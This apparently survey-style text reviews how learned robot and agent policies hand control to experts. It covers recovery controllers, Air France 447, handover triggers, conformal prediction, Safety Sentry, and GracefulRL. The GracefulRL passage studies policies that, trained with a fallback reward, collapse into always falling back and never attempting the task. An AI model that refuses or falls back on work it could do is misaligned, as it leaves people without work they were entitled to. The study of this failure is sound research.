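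The performance difference lemma still holds. If a completed trip counts as one point, the expert value is 0.99 at the start and 0.6 at handover. On a trip with a handover, the learned policy's actions lose 0.39 points before the operator takes over. On the other trips they gain 0.01. With handovers on 5 per cent of trips, the gains come to 0.0095 and the losses to 0.0195, which accounts for the drop from 99 to 98 per cent. A value-based trigger that used the true values would have handed over control before the full 0.39 was lost, but one that assumed a value of 0.99 in every state would register no loss.

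### Value estimates fail in the same places

Better value estimates would solve this, but they are usually learned from recordings of the expert's own driving. Training reduces a value network's average error over the recorded states, so it does not correct errors in states missing from the recordings. In those states, the network's output depends on the recorded states that look similar. A robot tilting off a kerb looks much like a robot standing next to one, and in the recordings the operator always drove away from the kerb without trouble. If the network puts the handover state at 0.95 when the true value is 0.6, the estimated loss is 0.04 instead of 0.39, and a trigger with a tolerance of 0.05 lets it through.

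The operator's lack of practice and the trigger's bad estimate have the same cause, so they tend to occur together. A very good expert can make the estimate worse, because her recordings contain few failures for the network to learn from.

Xue and colleagues train their value networks on warm-up runs in which the expert drives, with random noise added to its actions to cover more states. The noise pushes the vehicle off its usual line, so the recordings include the expert's corrections. How far from that line the recordings extend depends on how quickly the expert corrects. Suppose the noise moves a robot sideways by about 10 cm per step (one standard deviation), and the expert removes a fifth of any offset at each step. The offset then settles at a standard deviation of about 17 cm. An offset of one metre or more is at least six standard deviations out and would occur on about two steps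 in a billion. A learned policy that steers 10 cm the wrong way at every step would reach one metre in ten steps.

Tripling the noise would put the robot a metre off its line on about 5 per cent of steps, but it would also cause more crashes during warm-up. Those crashes are acceptable in a simulator but hard to justify on a pavement with people on it. Xue and colleagues also include the noise in the training targets, so the networks learn the return of a clumsier expert than the one who will take over. This probably makes the trigger more cautious near a drop, because the noisy expert is more likely to go over the edge.

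### Recovery controllers that caused more falls

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) measured how well an expert performs when it takes over. They trained simulated robots to run, with a separate recovery controller that took over to bring the robot upright whenever its height and tilt left a set range.

Daneshmand and colleagues compared two learned policies that had trained with the same controller on Ant, a four-legged robot. One had also learned to imitate the controller's actions, but only from successful recoveries. They logged every state in which the controller took over from each policy, then ran the controller again from that state. It kept the robot up in 91.3 per cent of 16,366 handovers from the policy that had imitated it (about 1,400 falls), and in 70.4 per cent of 35,150 handovers from the other (about 10,400 falls). Each figure comes from a single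 training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain. On two robots with more reliable controllers, the choice of learned policy made almost no difference.

An expert's success rate at handover therefore depends on the learned policy as well as the expert, so replacing either can change it.

Daneshmand and colleagues tested candidate controllers on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker that falls easily. They first screened the controllers offline. They let a walker move without help and saved its state each time it first crossed the trigger's threshold, until they had 200 states. Left uncontrolled, 88 to 97 per cent of these walkers fell within about 20 steps. A controller's catch rate is the share of the saved states from which it gets the walker back into the safe range. Daneshmand and colleagues then trained new walkers with each controller for 8 million steps, with ten runs per controller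 and the same trigger throughout.

| Controller's catch rate | Falls in training | Steps per fall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 9,634 | 830 | 636 |
| No controller | 37,954 | 211 | 848 |
| 72% | 120,080 | 67 | 29 |
| 58% | 115,608 | 69 | 30 |

The best controller cut falls by a factor of four but also reduced the reward by a quarter. The other two caused about three times as many falls as having no controller, and the walkers learned almost nothing.

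Repeated handovers explain part of this. If handovers are independent, a walker with the 97 per cent controller has a 74 per cent chance of surviving ten of them, and a walker with the 72 per cent controller has a 4 per cent chance. But that doesn't explain why a controller that catches most falls is worse than none. The controller probably took over just when the walker would otherwise have been learning to keep its balance. Daneshmand and colleagues describe a similar cycle on Ant, where robots kept returning to states from which recovery failed and never learned to avoid them.

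The effect also depended on how often the trigger fired. With an earlier trigger that fired much less often, there were only 1.1 to 1.45 times as many falls with the 58 per cent controller as with no controller. The 97 per cent controller hardly helped with that trigger, because most falls happened in episodes in which it never fired.

The catch rate predicted these outcomes, while a controller's return in its own training did not. This is good evidence for testing an expert from handover states, but it rests on three controllers and one robot. Nobody tested a controller with a catch rate between 72 and 97 per cent, so the rate below which a controller hurts rather than helps is unknown. The falls also happened during training, when the learned policy was at its worst. A finished policy would hand over less often, so a weak expert would reduce its performance less.

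### Average quality as a guide

In *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026) propose a rule for choosing how to use an expert based on how good it is on average. They compared five ways of training with an expert on four simulated tasks, using the same learning algorithm throughout and 50 or 100 runs per method. Three of the experts were conventional feedback controllers, and the fourth was a fixed rhythm of leg movements.

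| Task | Expert alone | Learner without an expert | Learners with an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly an aircraft in a circle | 4,766 | −6,099 | 3,211 to 9,651 |
| Control the levels in four tanks | 246 | 243 | 237 to 250 |
| Heat a glass furnace | 4,315 | 5,406 | 5,405 to 5,424 |
| Make a simulated cheetah run | 291 | 667 | 739 to 818 |

The aircraft's expert scored only about half as much as the best learners, but without it the learner crashed and scored far below zero. An expert's average score can therefore understate or overstate how useful it is in the states where it takes over.

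Berthelot and colleagues identify three ways in which the methods fail.

The first problem affects methods that, at each step, take whichever action has the higher estimated value, the expert's or the learner's. In states where the system chooses the expert's action, it records only that action's result. It doesn't update its estimate for the learner's action, so it may keep choosing the expert's even after the learner has improved. On the tanks, the method of this type ended slightly below the learner without an expert (239 against 243). The effect did not appear on the furnace.

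Residual methods fail differently, because they add only a limited correction to the expert's action and so must stay close to it even when the expert is bad. On the aircraft, the residual learner scored 3,211 while the others scored more than 9,200. On the tanks, where the expert was already good, the same limit helped, because the learner matched the expert from the start.

The third failure affects a method in which the expert acts only for the first part of training. If the expert was badly tuned, the learner starts from bad data and can't get better data from the expert later. When Berthelot and colleagues randomly altered the settings of the aircraft's controller, this method, which had been the best on that task, fell to −6,590.

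They base their recommendations on these failures. If the expert gets at least 90 per cent of the reward a learner could get, they recommend the residual method. If it gets less than about 60 per cent, they advise against that method and recommend either choosing between the expert's and the learner's actions by value, or letting the expert begin each episode and hand over earlier as training goes on. Where an episode can end in a crash, or the expert may be badly tuned, they recommend this gradual handover or their own method, EDGE, which chooses between the expert and the learner at random, with odds that depend on cautious value estimates.

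The rule is hard to apply. Berthelot and colleagues define expert quality as the expert's return divided by that of a learner trained without an expert, but on the aircraft task that learner's return was negative, so the ratio would be meaningless. The percentages they report match dividing by the return of the best learner of any kind, which engineers know only after trying all the methods. Most rows of the rule are also based on a single task.

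With the badly tuned expert, EDGE earned −4,745 on the aircraft. This was better than −6,590 but far below the roughly 6,230 it had earned in 300,000 steps of training with the well-tuned expert. No method in the comparison could make up for the badly tuned expert's poor flying.

Berthelot and colleagues advise deploying the expert alone for the tanks and the furnace, because they conclude that no learner trained with it does better. This is reasonable for the tanks, where the differences are small, but it contradicts their own results for the furnace, where every learner earned about 25 per cent more than the expert. The true gap may be smaller, because the expert's figure is a plain average over runs that varied a lot, while the learners' figures leave out the best and worst quarters.

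### Air France 447

A human expert has further problems that a recovery controller doesn't, such as surprise and loss of practice. The crash of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009, with 228 people on board, is a well-documented case. The Airbus A330's autopilot followed rules written by engineers rather than a learned policy, and it disconnected by design when its speed measurements disagreed. The case is relevant because of what happened after the pilots took over.

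According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigators, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting, and the two copilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night, in turbulence and near the aircraft's maximum altitude. The pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply. In less than a minute the aircraft had climbed out of the range in which it could keep flying. It then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

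The pilots held the required licences, but neither had trained in flight for manual handling or unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, in exercises where they expected the warning. BEA thinks that the pilot flying may have remembered a nose-up angle of about 12.5 degrees from the stall procedure for take-off. That angle makes sense near the ground, with power to spare, but it makes a stall worse in the thin air at cruising altitude. An expert in an unfamiliar state may therefore do worse than act at random, because she may confidently apply the right answer to a different situation.

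The handover came early enough. BEA judged that the other pilot's corrections to the flight path, though imprecise, would have been sufficient in the short term if the pilot flying had followed them. The aircraft was in the recoverable set for a crew that had practised for this, but these two pilots flew it out of that set. Engineers who compute the recoverable set for an ideal pilot will therefore overestimate the range of states from which a real pilot can recover.

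The sensor fault that caused the handover also misled the pilots who took over. The displayed speeds were wrong for up to about a minute. Later, the stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the data it relied on. Lowering the nose, which was the correct action, could make the warning start again. At least twice, the pilot responded by pulling the nose back up.

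Earlier flights had also lost their speed readings. Crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure, but their aircraft had not strayed far from their flight paths, so the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities considered the risk under control. An expert who lacks skill can still have a good record of handovers if most of them were easy.

We can't estimate a success rate for pilots from one accident, let alone for people who supervise delivery robots. BEA also attributes this accident to a combination of causes, including confusing displays and poor coordination between the pilots. But the accident does show that a qualified expert can fail from a recoverable state, and that practice in other states may not help.

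### Practising and measuring from handover states

The obvious remedy is to train the expert in the states where it will have to take over. Engineers can log the states that trigger the fallback, recreate them in a simulator and train the controller or the operator from there. The BEA recommended that crews regularly practise recovering from stalls, including at high altitude, and train in scenarios that surprise them.

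Such practice has limits. BEA found it difficult or even impossible for a simulator to reproduce all the ways speed readings fail, and a pilot who knows the scenario isn't startled by it. Practice can also involve many failures. Ant's recovery controller fell 17,723 times in its own training before it was ready. If those falls are counted, training with the controller reduces falls by a factor of 2, rather than 43, compared with training without one, though later training runs can reuse the controller.

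Human experts also need to keep practising, and a better learned policy gives them fewer chances. The combination of policy and expert can still fail less often. If handovers fall from 2.5 to 1.25 per cent of trips and the operator's success rate drops from 60 to 40 per cent for lack of practice, failures fall from 1 per cent of trips to 0.75 per cent. Her success rate would have to drop below 20 per cent for total failures to rise. But each handover becomes more likely to fail, which matters if the remaining handovers are also the ones with the worst consequences.

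Engineers can also train the learned policy so that when it gets into trouble, it is in a state where the expert can help. This is a plausible reason for the difference between 91.3 and 70.4 per cent on Ant. Imitating only the recoveries that worked seems to have drawn the robot towards states that its weak controller could handle. The variant that filtered recoveries this way reached the target reward in all ten runs, while no variant without the filter did so in more than two of ten.

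Whatever the training, the relevant measure is the expert's success rate after a handover. Testing from 200 handover states, as on Walker2D, is enough to distinguish a controller that succeeds 97 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 72 per cent of the time, but not to certify a very low failure rate. Even if the expert succeeds all 200 times, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1.5 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

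A low success rate after handover may reflect difficult trips rather than mistakes by the learned policy. Suppose handovers happen on 2 per cent of trips, all on streets blocked by roadworks, where the operator would have completed only half the trips if she had driven from the start. Completing 60 per cent after a handover is then an improvement. Engineers can check whether the policy lowers performance by having the operator drive a random sample of trips from start to finish and comparing her results with those of the policy and operator together.

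The measurement also goes out of date when the learned policy changes, because a new policy makes new mistakes. Collecting 200 fresh handovers takes about 20,000 trips if the policy calls the operator on one trip in a hundred, and about 200,000 if it improves to one in a thousand.

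## Deciding at run time when to hand over

Even a perfect expert can't help if the robot fails to call her. The trigger that decides when to hand over can make two kinds of error. A miss leaves the learned policy in charge of a step that loses value, and a false alarm calls the expert when the learned policy would have coped.

### What misses and false alarms cost

By the performance difference lemma, the combined policy can fall behind the expert only on steps where the learned policy acts. Count such a step as a miss if it loses more than the tolerance ε. Let m be the share of discounted time that the combined policy spends on misses, λ the learned policy's whole share, and u the most that one wrong action can lose. Then

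J(π_C) ≥ J(π_E) − ((λ − m)ε + mu)/(1 − γ).

Suppose ε = 0, γ = 0.99 and one step in a thousand is a miss. The possible loss is 0.2 points beside a low kerb, where u is 2, and 9.9 points on top of the wall, where u is 99, so a detector that is good enough on one street can be useless on another.

False alarms don't appear in the formula because the expert's steps contribute zero. A false alarm takes up the expert's time and loses any extra return the learned policy would have earned over her. It can't make the combination perform worse than the expert alone unless the takeover itself does harm, for example because she needs a moment to work out where the robot is.

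Most alarms will be false if danger is rare. Suppose 100 steps in 100,000 need a handover, and the detector flags 99 per cent of those steps and 1 per cent of the rest. It then raises 99 justified alarms and 999 false ones. An operator who learns that about nine alarms in ten are false may stop looking closely at the justified ones too.

A common way to reduce false alarms is to hand over only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, requiring three in a row would cut their rate from one in a hundred to one in a million. In practice the gain is smaller, because one odd shadow can set off the detector for several steps in a row. The rule also delays every handover by two steps and never triggers one for a danger that lasts a single step.

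Both kinds of error also change where the robot goes next. After a miss, the robot may turn into an alley where nobody has tested the detector, and after a false alarm, the operator may move it across the road, where the detector works less well. Error rates measured while the learned policy drove alone can therefore be wrong for the combined policy, and m depends on where the combined policy goes.

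### What a trigger can measure

Engineers have tried many signals, and most belong to one of six types.

| Signal | The trigger fires when | Typical miss | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | The robot reaches a listed place or proposes a listed action | A danger nobody listed | A listed junction with no traffic |
| Novelty | The input looks unlike the training data | A bad action in a familiar place | New but harmless scenery |
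| Disagreement | Separately trained policies choose different actions | A mistake they all make | Several actions are equally good |
| Action confidence | The policy gives no action a high probability | A confident mistake | Two actions are equally good |
| Value uncertainty | Separately trained value networks give different estimates | An error they share | The values are unclear but the right action is obvious |
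| Predicted failure | A model trained on good and bad outcomes expects a bad one | A kind of failure missing from its data | A clumsy trip that would have recovered |

A fixed list is easy to inspect and gives the same result every time, but it misses dangers that nobody marked as hard, such as the fork.

The other five signals use something the system computes as it runs, but none is the quantity in the formula. For example, whether a state is new does not determine whether it is harmless or about to go wrong. The value-based trigger does estimate that quantity, and value uncertainty can be used to guess when its estimates are unreliable.

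### An early comparison in video streaming

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three of these signals on a task where mistakes do little harm. A video player chooses the picture quality for each four-second piece of video. Its score rises with quality and falls with pauses and sudden changes in quality. The learned policy was Pensieve, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the expert was a simple rule called Buffer-Based.

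The experiments used six sets of network conditions, two recorded (from a Norwegian 3G network and a Belgian 4G network) and four artificial. Pensieve beat the simple rule in all six cases when it ran under the conditions it had trained on. In the 30 pairings where training and test conditions differed, it usually did worse than the rule, and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random.

The novelty trigger used the average and spread of recent download speeds, and handed over after three unfamiliar readings in a row. The action trigger used five copies of Pensieve trained from different starting weights and measured how much their choices differed. The value trigger did the same with the estimates of five value networks for a single policy. To make the comparison fair, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three systems scored the same under familiar conditions. That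 score was higher than the simple rule's but lower than Pensieve's. It was lower because false alarms handed control to the simple rule, which was the weaker policy under those conditions.

Under unfamiliar conditions, all three triggers improved on Pensieve alone in the worst case, the average and the median. The novelty trigger had the best worst case and the best average, and the value trigger had the best single result. The action trigger's worst case was much worse than the other two triggers', and its average over the 30 pairings was below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five copies had learned different but equally good ways to stream video. The copies then disagreed even under familiar conditions, so the threshold had to be set high, which made real problems hard to detect.

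Novelty detection was also by far the fastest to train, taking less than eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each copy of Pensieve and four for each value network. But its input was a short summary of download speeds, which were exactly what had changed, whereas a camera image can change in many ways that don't matter.

### Nineteen environments and no winner

Danesh and colleagues, whose scoring rule penalizes each step the expert takes, tested triggers much more widely. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench, covers 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. They compared 23 methods and trained and tested more than 2,600 triggers.

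The learned policy in these tests has mastered its training tasks and is then run on different ones, such as larger mazes or harder game levels. The expert is available only then, so engineers have to choose the trigger and its threshold without seeing the new tasks or the expert.

Danesh and colleagues solve this by simulating deployment. The training tasks stand in for the new tasks, and the learned policy, which is good at the training tasks, stands in for the expert. A weaker policy, trained in the same way on only a few of those tasks, stands in for the learned policy. The engineers test each candidate trigger in this simulation and deploy the one that scores best.

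The rehearsal works only if the weak policy is about as bad at the old tasks as the learned policy will be at the new ones. To check this, the engineers need to know how well the learned policy does on the new tasks, which is hard to know because they haven't seen those tasks. Danesh and colleagues accepted a weak policy if it scored at most half of the learned policy's score on the training tasks and at most five times its score on the new ones. They left out environments where they couldn't build such a policy, and they note that the rehearsal did poorly in many of those. The published results therefore come from environments that suit the method. In 14 of those 19 environments, the best trigger was one chosen by rehearsal.

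No method performed best in more than three environments. One of the strongest called the expert at random, with a probability tuned in the rehearsal. A random trigger uses no information about where help is needed, so a more elaborate trigger that performs worse can't have had much useful information either.

Triggers based on action confidence clearly beat the novelty detector in 10 of the 19 environments, although novelty detection did well in the streaming results. Danesh and colleagues tested only one novelty detector, Deep SVDD, which learns a compact region around the training data and flags whatever falls outside it. They suggest that simple confidence scores are often enough when the new tasks affect how the policy behaves more than how the world looks. For example, a harder level of the same game can look much like the levels used in training.

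Danesh and colleagues also looked for the weak point by replacing one part of the process at a time. Choosing thresholds on the real test tasks instead of in the rehearsal helped little except in two games. Replacing the triggers with neural networks trained on the test tasks, with the real expert present, brought large gains in 10 environments. They conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule. That may be right, but some of the gain probably comes from training on the test tasks with the expert.

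### Learning to predict failure

A trigger can also learn directly from failed runs. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (Ablett, Marić and Kelly, 2020) trains a network to tell an expert's actions from those of the learned policy. If the network rates the robot's behaviour as unlike the expert's for several steps in a row, the robot stops and asks a human whether it was about to fail.

The human's feedback adjusts the trigger. If the human says the robot would have been fine, the required number of steps goes up. If the human has to stop the robot without an alarm, the number goes down. Engineers therefore don't have to choose a threshold by hand, a requirement that Ablett and colleagues consider a weakness of novelty detectors. But this works only while somebody is watching. Otherwise nobody reports the misses while every false alarm still gets an answer, so the number can only go up and the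 trigger fires less and less. The method also assumes that stopping is harmless, so Ablett and colleagues limit it to slow tasks such as handling objects on a table.

In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) estimate where a robot arm's policy will succeed. The policy learned from 45 demonstrations per task to pick up a sweet, or to pick it up and put it in a bowl. To collect failures without breaking anything, they built a simulated copy of the scene from 100 photographs, which took about 20 minutes. They then ran the policy in it about 500 times per task while moving the objects and disturbing the arm. Roughly 40 per cent of the runs failed.

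At each moment the system scores whether the camera can see the object, whether the object looks like those in the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. A small network combines the three into a margin h, which is positive when all is well. The estimate Q then looks ahead to the worst moment still to come:

Q(s, a) = min(h(s, a), γQ(s′, a′)),

where a′ is the policy's next action. An ordinary value adds up rewards, so a good stretch can make up for a bad one. The minimum doesn't allow this, which suits a task where one dropped glass is a failure.

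On held-out data, Q misclassified 0.84 per cent of unsafe cases as safe and 1.58 per cent of safe cases as unsafe. Ahmed and Begum also tested disagreement among five policies on 480 runs. Disagreement scored 0.525 at separating safe from unsafe steps, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The five policies had learned from the same demonstrations, and when one was about to fail, the others tended to propose the same wrong action.

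When Q is negative, TAIL-Safe adjusts the proposed action slightly in the direction that raises Q, rather than calling an expert, and halts if ten adjustments aren't enough. With objects moved by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 30 degrees, the success rate rose from 20–25 per cent to 100 per cent in 200 simulated and 50 real trials of each task. Fifty successes in 50 trials are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. With larger displacements the estimate became unreliable, and some real grasps failed even though the simulated copy had predicted success.

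The warning came 0.41 seconds ahead on average, which is enough time for a correction computed in a few milliseconds. However accurate the detector is, a remote operator who needs two seconds to take control would do so more than a second and a half too late.

### Promising a success rate

All of these triggers need a threshold, and a raw confidence score is a poor guide to choosing one, because a network may be right only 60 per cent of the time when its confidence score is 90 per cent. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the threshold from past cases so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit, however inaccurate the confidence scores are.

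*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies conformal prediction to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. For example, a robot told to put the bowl in the microwave may see a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model lists four possible next steps, adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and assigns each a confidence score. The robot keeps every option whose score is above a threshold. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a human to choose.

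The threshold comes from N earlier cases for which people have marked the right answer. For each case, the engineers compute a score, 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer, so a high score means the model did badly. Suppose N is 99 and the aim is to succeed 85 per cent of the time. The engineers sort the scores from low to high and take the 85th as the threshold. In a new case, the robot keeps all options that score no higher than the threshold.

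The proof assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. The score of the new case's right answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has an 85 per cent chance of being among the lowest 85. When it is, the right answer is among the options kept, and the robot either carries it out or offers it to the human, who picks it. This holds even if the language model is poor, but a poor model keeps more options, so the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to an older model with a bias towards certain answer letters, planning success stayed on target at 87 per cent, but the robot asked for help in 86 per cent of cases, up from 67 per cent.

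Tasks with several steps need more care because each action affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues treat the whole task as one case and score it by the step where the model had least confidence in the right answer. The robot always took the right action in the calibration tasks, and in deployment it does so until the right answer first falls outside the set. Up to that point, the new task unfolds as a calibration task would, so the ranking argument still applies.

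This guarantee is weaker than doing no worse than the expert. Ren and colleagues assume that the human always answers correctly, so a human who made every decision would never choose wrongly, while the combined system may do so in up to 15 per cent of cases. The 85 per cent is also an average over all cases, so a robot that always succeeds with plastic bowls and always fails with metal ones would meet the target if metal bowls came up less than 15 per cent of the time.

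In 50 trials of sorting toy food, with a target of 75 per cent, the robot's plans were right in 76 per cent of trials and the task succeeded in 74 per cent. Without help, the task succeeded in only 38 per cent, but the robot asked for help at least once in 92 per cent of the trials. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85 per cent, the plans were right 87 per cent of the time but the tasks succeeded only 76 per cent of the time. The gap arose because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, whereas the theorem assumes that it can carry out whatever it chooses.

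### When the new cases differ from the old

The ranking argument fails if the new cases come from a different source than the calibration cases. Suppose engineers calibrate the robot with colleagues who give clear instructions, then put it in a home where people mumble. The model will tend to have less confidence in the right answer, so the right answer will miss the cut-off more often. The success rate may drop to 60 per cent while the robot keeps applying the 85 per cent threshold, and the engineers would discover the drop only by checking outcomes.

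The system can also cause the change itself. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that using calibrated scores to update safety margins changes how the machines behave, which can change the scores and void the guarantee. Its method allows for that change when setting the threshold.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, recalibrate after each round of retraining for the same reason. They also deal with the fumbling robot. Their system samples ten action sequences from the learned policy and predicts the outcome of each with a world model. A vision-language model then chooses among written descriptions of those outcomes. To the extent that the predictions are right, these options are all things the policy can do. A further option, "none of the above", covers the case where the policy can't do the task. If several options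 remain, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a human to take the controls.

Separating the two requests saves human effort because answering a question is much quicker than steering an arm. The table shows the share of steps on which a human intervened, counting each question as one step.

| Task | Calibrated system | Human decides when to step in | Policies disagree |
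|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Insert a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Put a nut on a peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

Disagreement between policies was again the worst trigger, probably for the same reason as in video streaming. There are several good ways to grasp a cup, and policies that choose different ones trigger a handover when none is needed. Yuan and colleagues calibrated on 80 cases and tested on 40, too few to distinguish a true success rate of 85 per cent from one of 75.

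The threshold's guarantee depends on which cases engineers use to calibrate it. *Robots That Ask For Help* used cases with known right answers, so its threshold limits misses. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates a failure detector for a two-armed robot using only runs in which nothing went wrong. Its threshold therefore limits false alarms to a chosen rate but doesn't guarantee how many failures the detector will catch. According to the paper, worn parts, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate the robot all weaken the guarantee.

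Calibrating on whole runs has its own drawback. In *Episode-Calibrated Action Prefixes from Robot-Object Graph Forecasts* (2026), the robot plans several moves and carries out only as many as its predictions are reliable enough to support, possibly none. The method scores each calibration run by its largest prediction error, so one hard-to-predict moment of contact makes the robot more cautious throughout.

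### Language models that learn to fall back

Training can build the decision to hand over into the policy, so a separate detector isn't always necessary. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value c in between for falling back. Falling back might mean saying "I don't know", undoing changes or passing the task to another model. A policy that maximised this reward would attempt a task whenever its chance of success was above c, and fall back otherwise.

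Training often fails to achieve this. Arora and colleagues showed this in SafeMaze, using a small image-processing network in place of a language model. The network has 50 steps to reach a goal in a maze, and hitting a wall or running out of time is an error. It can also take a clear passage to a safe square, which counts as falling back. With c = 0.4, two standard training methods soon produced a policy that always went to the safe square without attempting the maze.

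This happens because the policy starts out bad at mazes. If it solves 20 per cent of the mazes it attempts, an attempt earns 0.2 on average, less than the 0.4 it gets for the safe square, so training shifts it towards the safe square. It then attempts fewer mazes and gets less practice. With more practice it might have learned to solve 80 per cent of them, making an attempt worth twice as much as the safe square, but it stops attempting them before it gets that good. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks in proportion to the share of runs that don't end in the dominant outcome.

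The fallback reward therefore has to stay below the policy's current success rate. With one of the standard methods, every tested value of 0.3 or more led to constant fallback. At 0.2, close to the initial success rate, the policy kept solving some mazes but soon stopped improving. At 0.1, it stopped using the safe square and made many errors. Raising the fallback reward as the success rate improved worked better than any fixed value.

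Their own method, GracefulRL, changes what training maximises to

(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E),

where p_S is the chance of success and p_E the chance of an error. As p_S approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so a policy that never attempts the task is under strong pressure to start again. In SafeMaze this gave more successes and fewer errors than the alternatives. It can still collapse if successes are too rare to show up in training. At c = 0.8, it did so with 16 or 32 attempts per update but not with 64.

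Arora and colleagues then trained language models. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, the most cautious setting cut a small model's error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 points. The model must have declined at least 73 per cent of the problems, and at least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong. In the game Minesweeper, rewarding fallback raised the success rate from 67.4 to 77.4 per cent and cut errors from 17 to 6 per cent. Without the reward, the model took more risks towards the end of a game, when it could score only by a lucky guess.

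No expert took over in these tests, and falling back earned the same reward, c, on every problem. For a system with an expert, the natural reward would be the expert value of the state at handover, minus a penalty for her time. A fixed c is too high for problems that she can't solve either and too low for those she would solve quickly.

### Agents that ask before acting

Software agents, which are language models that send emails, edit records and run commands, can pass a single action to a person and then carry on. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to check each proposed action and choose between carrying it out, asking the user and refusing. Many existing systems instead ask about every command of the types on a fixed list, so an agent needs the same permission to write to a scratch file as to delete a home directory.

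The trained model failed to ask a question for 5 per cent of the actions that needed one, and asked needlessly for 5 per cent of the actions that were fine to carry out. Among 18 general-purpose models with no training for the task, most of those that rarely asked needlessly also failed to ask when they should have.

| Model | Asked needlessly | Failed to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 5.1% | 5.0% |
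| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.7% | 57.8% |

The comparison favours the trained model because it had learned from thousands of examples labelled under the same rules as the test, while the others had only a written prompt. Two language models wrote the labels, and Chen and colleagues checked the whole test set themselves.

Engineers can adjust the balance between the two errors without retraining by changing one threshold. The sum of the two error rates was lowest at a threshold of 0.78 for a password manager, where the model should ask readily, and 0.38 for a ticketing system. Refusals don't depend on the threshold, so engineers can't accidentally disable them when they change it to reduce the number of questions.

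Chen and colleagues excluded one service, an email system, from training. On that service, the model asked needlessly about 16.5 per cent of harmless actions, three times the earlier rate, and failed to ask in 7.7 per cent of the cases where it should have. Most of the extra errors were needless questions, but the training does not ensure that this will hold for other unfamiliar services.

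## Stopping when the environment has changed since training

A trigger that works in one city may fail in another, just as conformal thresholds and Safety Sentry became less reliable on unfamiliar cases. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) proves a guarantee that holds however much the environment has changed. In its method, called selective imitation, the learned policy copies the expert and stops when the training recordings no longer determine what she would do.

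The engineers have two sets of recordings. The first contains m trips in the training environment, with every state and the operator's every action. The second contains n trips by the same operator in the test environment, where the robot will work, but shows only the states she passed through, like dashcam video without the steering commands. Her policy and the costs are the same in both environments, but the starting states and the effects of actions may differ in any way. Goel and colleagues use costs of up to 1 per step instead of rewards, and write C_max for the maximum total cost of a trip.

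### Why more training data does not help

Suppose every junction in the training city is dry and every junction in the new city is icy. Two candidate policies agree at every dry junction, but on ice one steers left and the other steers right. Both fit the training recordings perfectly, and another million dry trips would not distinguish them.

The video from the new city isn't enough to tell how the operator steered either, because nobody knows how the car responds on ice. If the car moves left, she may have steered left, or she may have steered right and slid. A robot that has to act will be wrong for one of these two possible operators, so it needs the option to stop.

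The robot can still drive through a new state if every candidate that fits the recordings would do the same thing there, whereas a trigger based on coverage would call the operator. Selective imitation can therefore stop much less often, but it requires the engineers' list of candidates to include the operator's actual policy.

The video is useful for deciding which disagreements matter. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) covers the single-step version of the problem, in which a classifier may decline to label an example. In one of its examples, adapted here to the robot, the operator takes a detour only when the temperature is within some narrow band, and no training trip fell within it. The band could lie in any gap between the temperatures recorded in training. A cautious robot would therefore have to stop whenever the temperature fell in a gap, even on ordinary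 days in the training city. If it also has recordings from the new city, it needs to stop only in gaps that contain many of that city's temperatures.

### Completeness and soundness

Goel and colleagues require two things of the learned policy and its stopping rule. Completeness means that it rarely stops in the training environment: the chance of a stop at any point in a trip there is at most ε. Soundness means that its stopped regret in the test environment is at most ε, where

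stopped regret = E_L[cost before the stop] − E_E[cost before the stop].

E_L is the average over trips by the learned policy, and E_E is the average over trips by the expert. The same stopping rule ends trips early in both cases. A robot can be perfectly sound by never moving or perfectly complete by never stopping, so each requirement is trivial to meet without the other.

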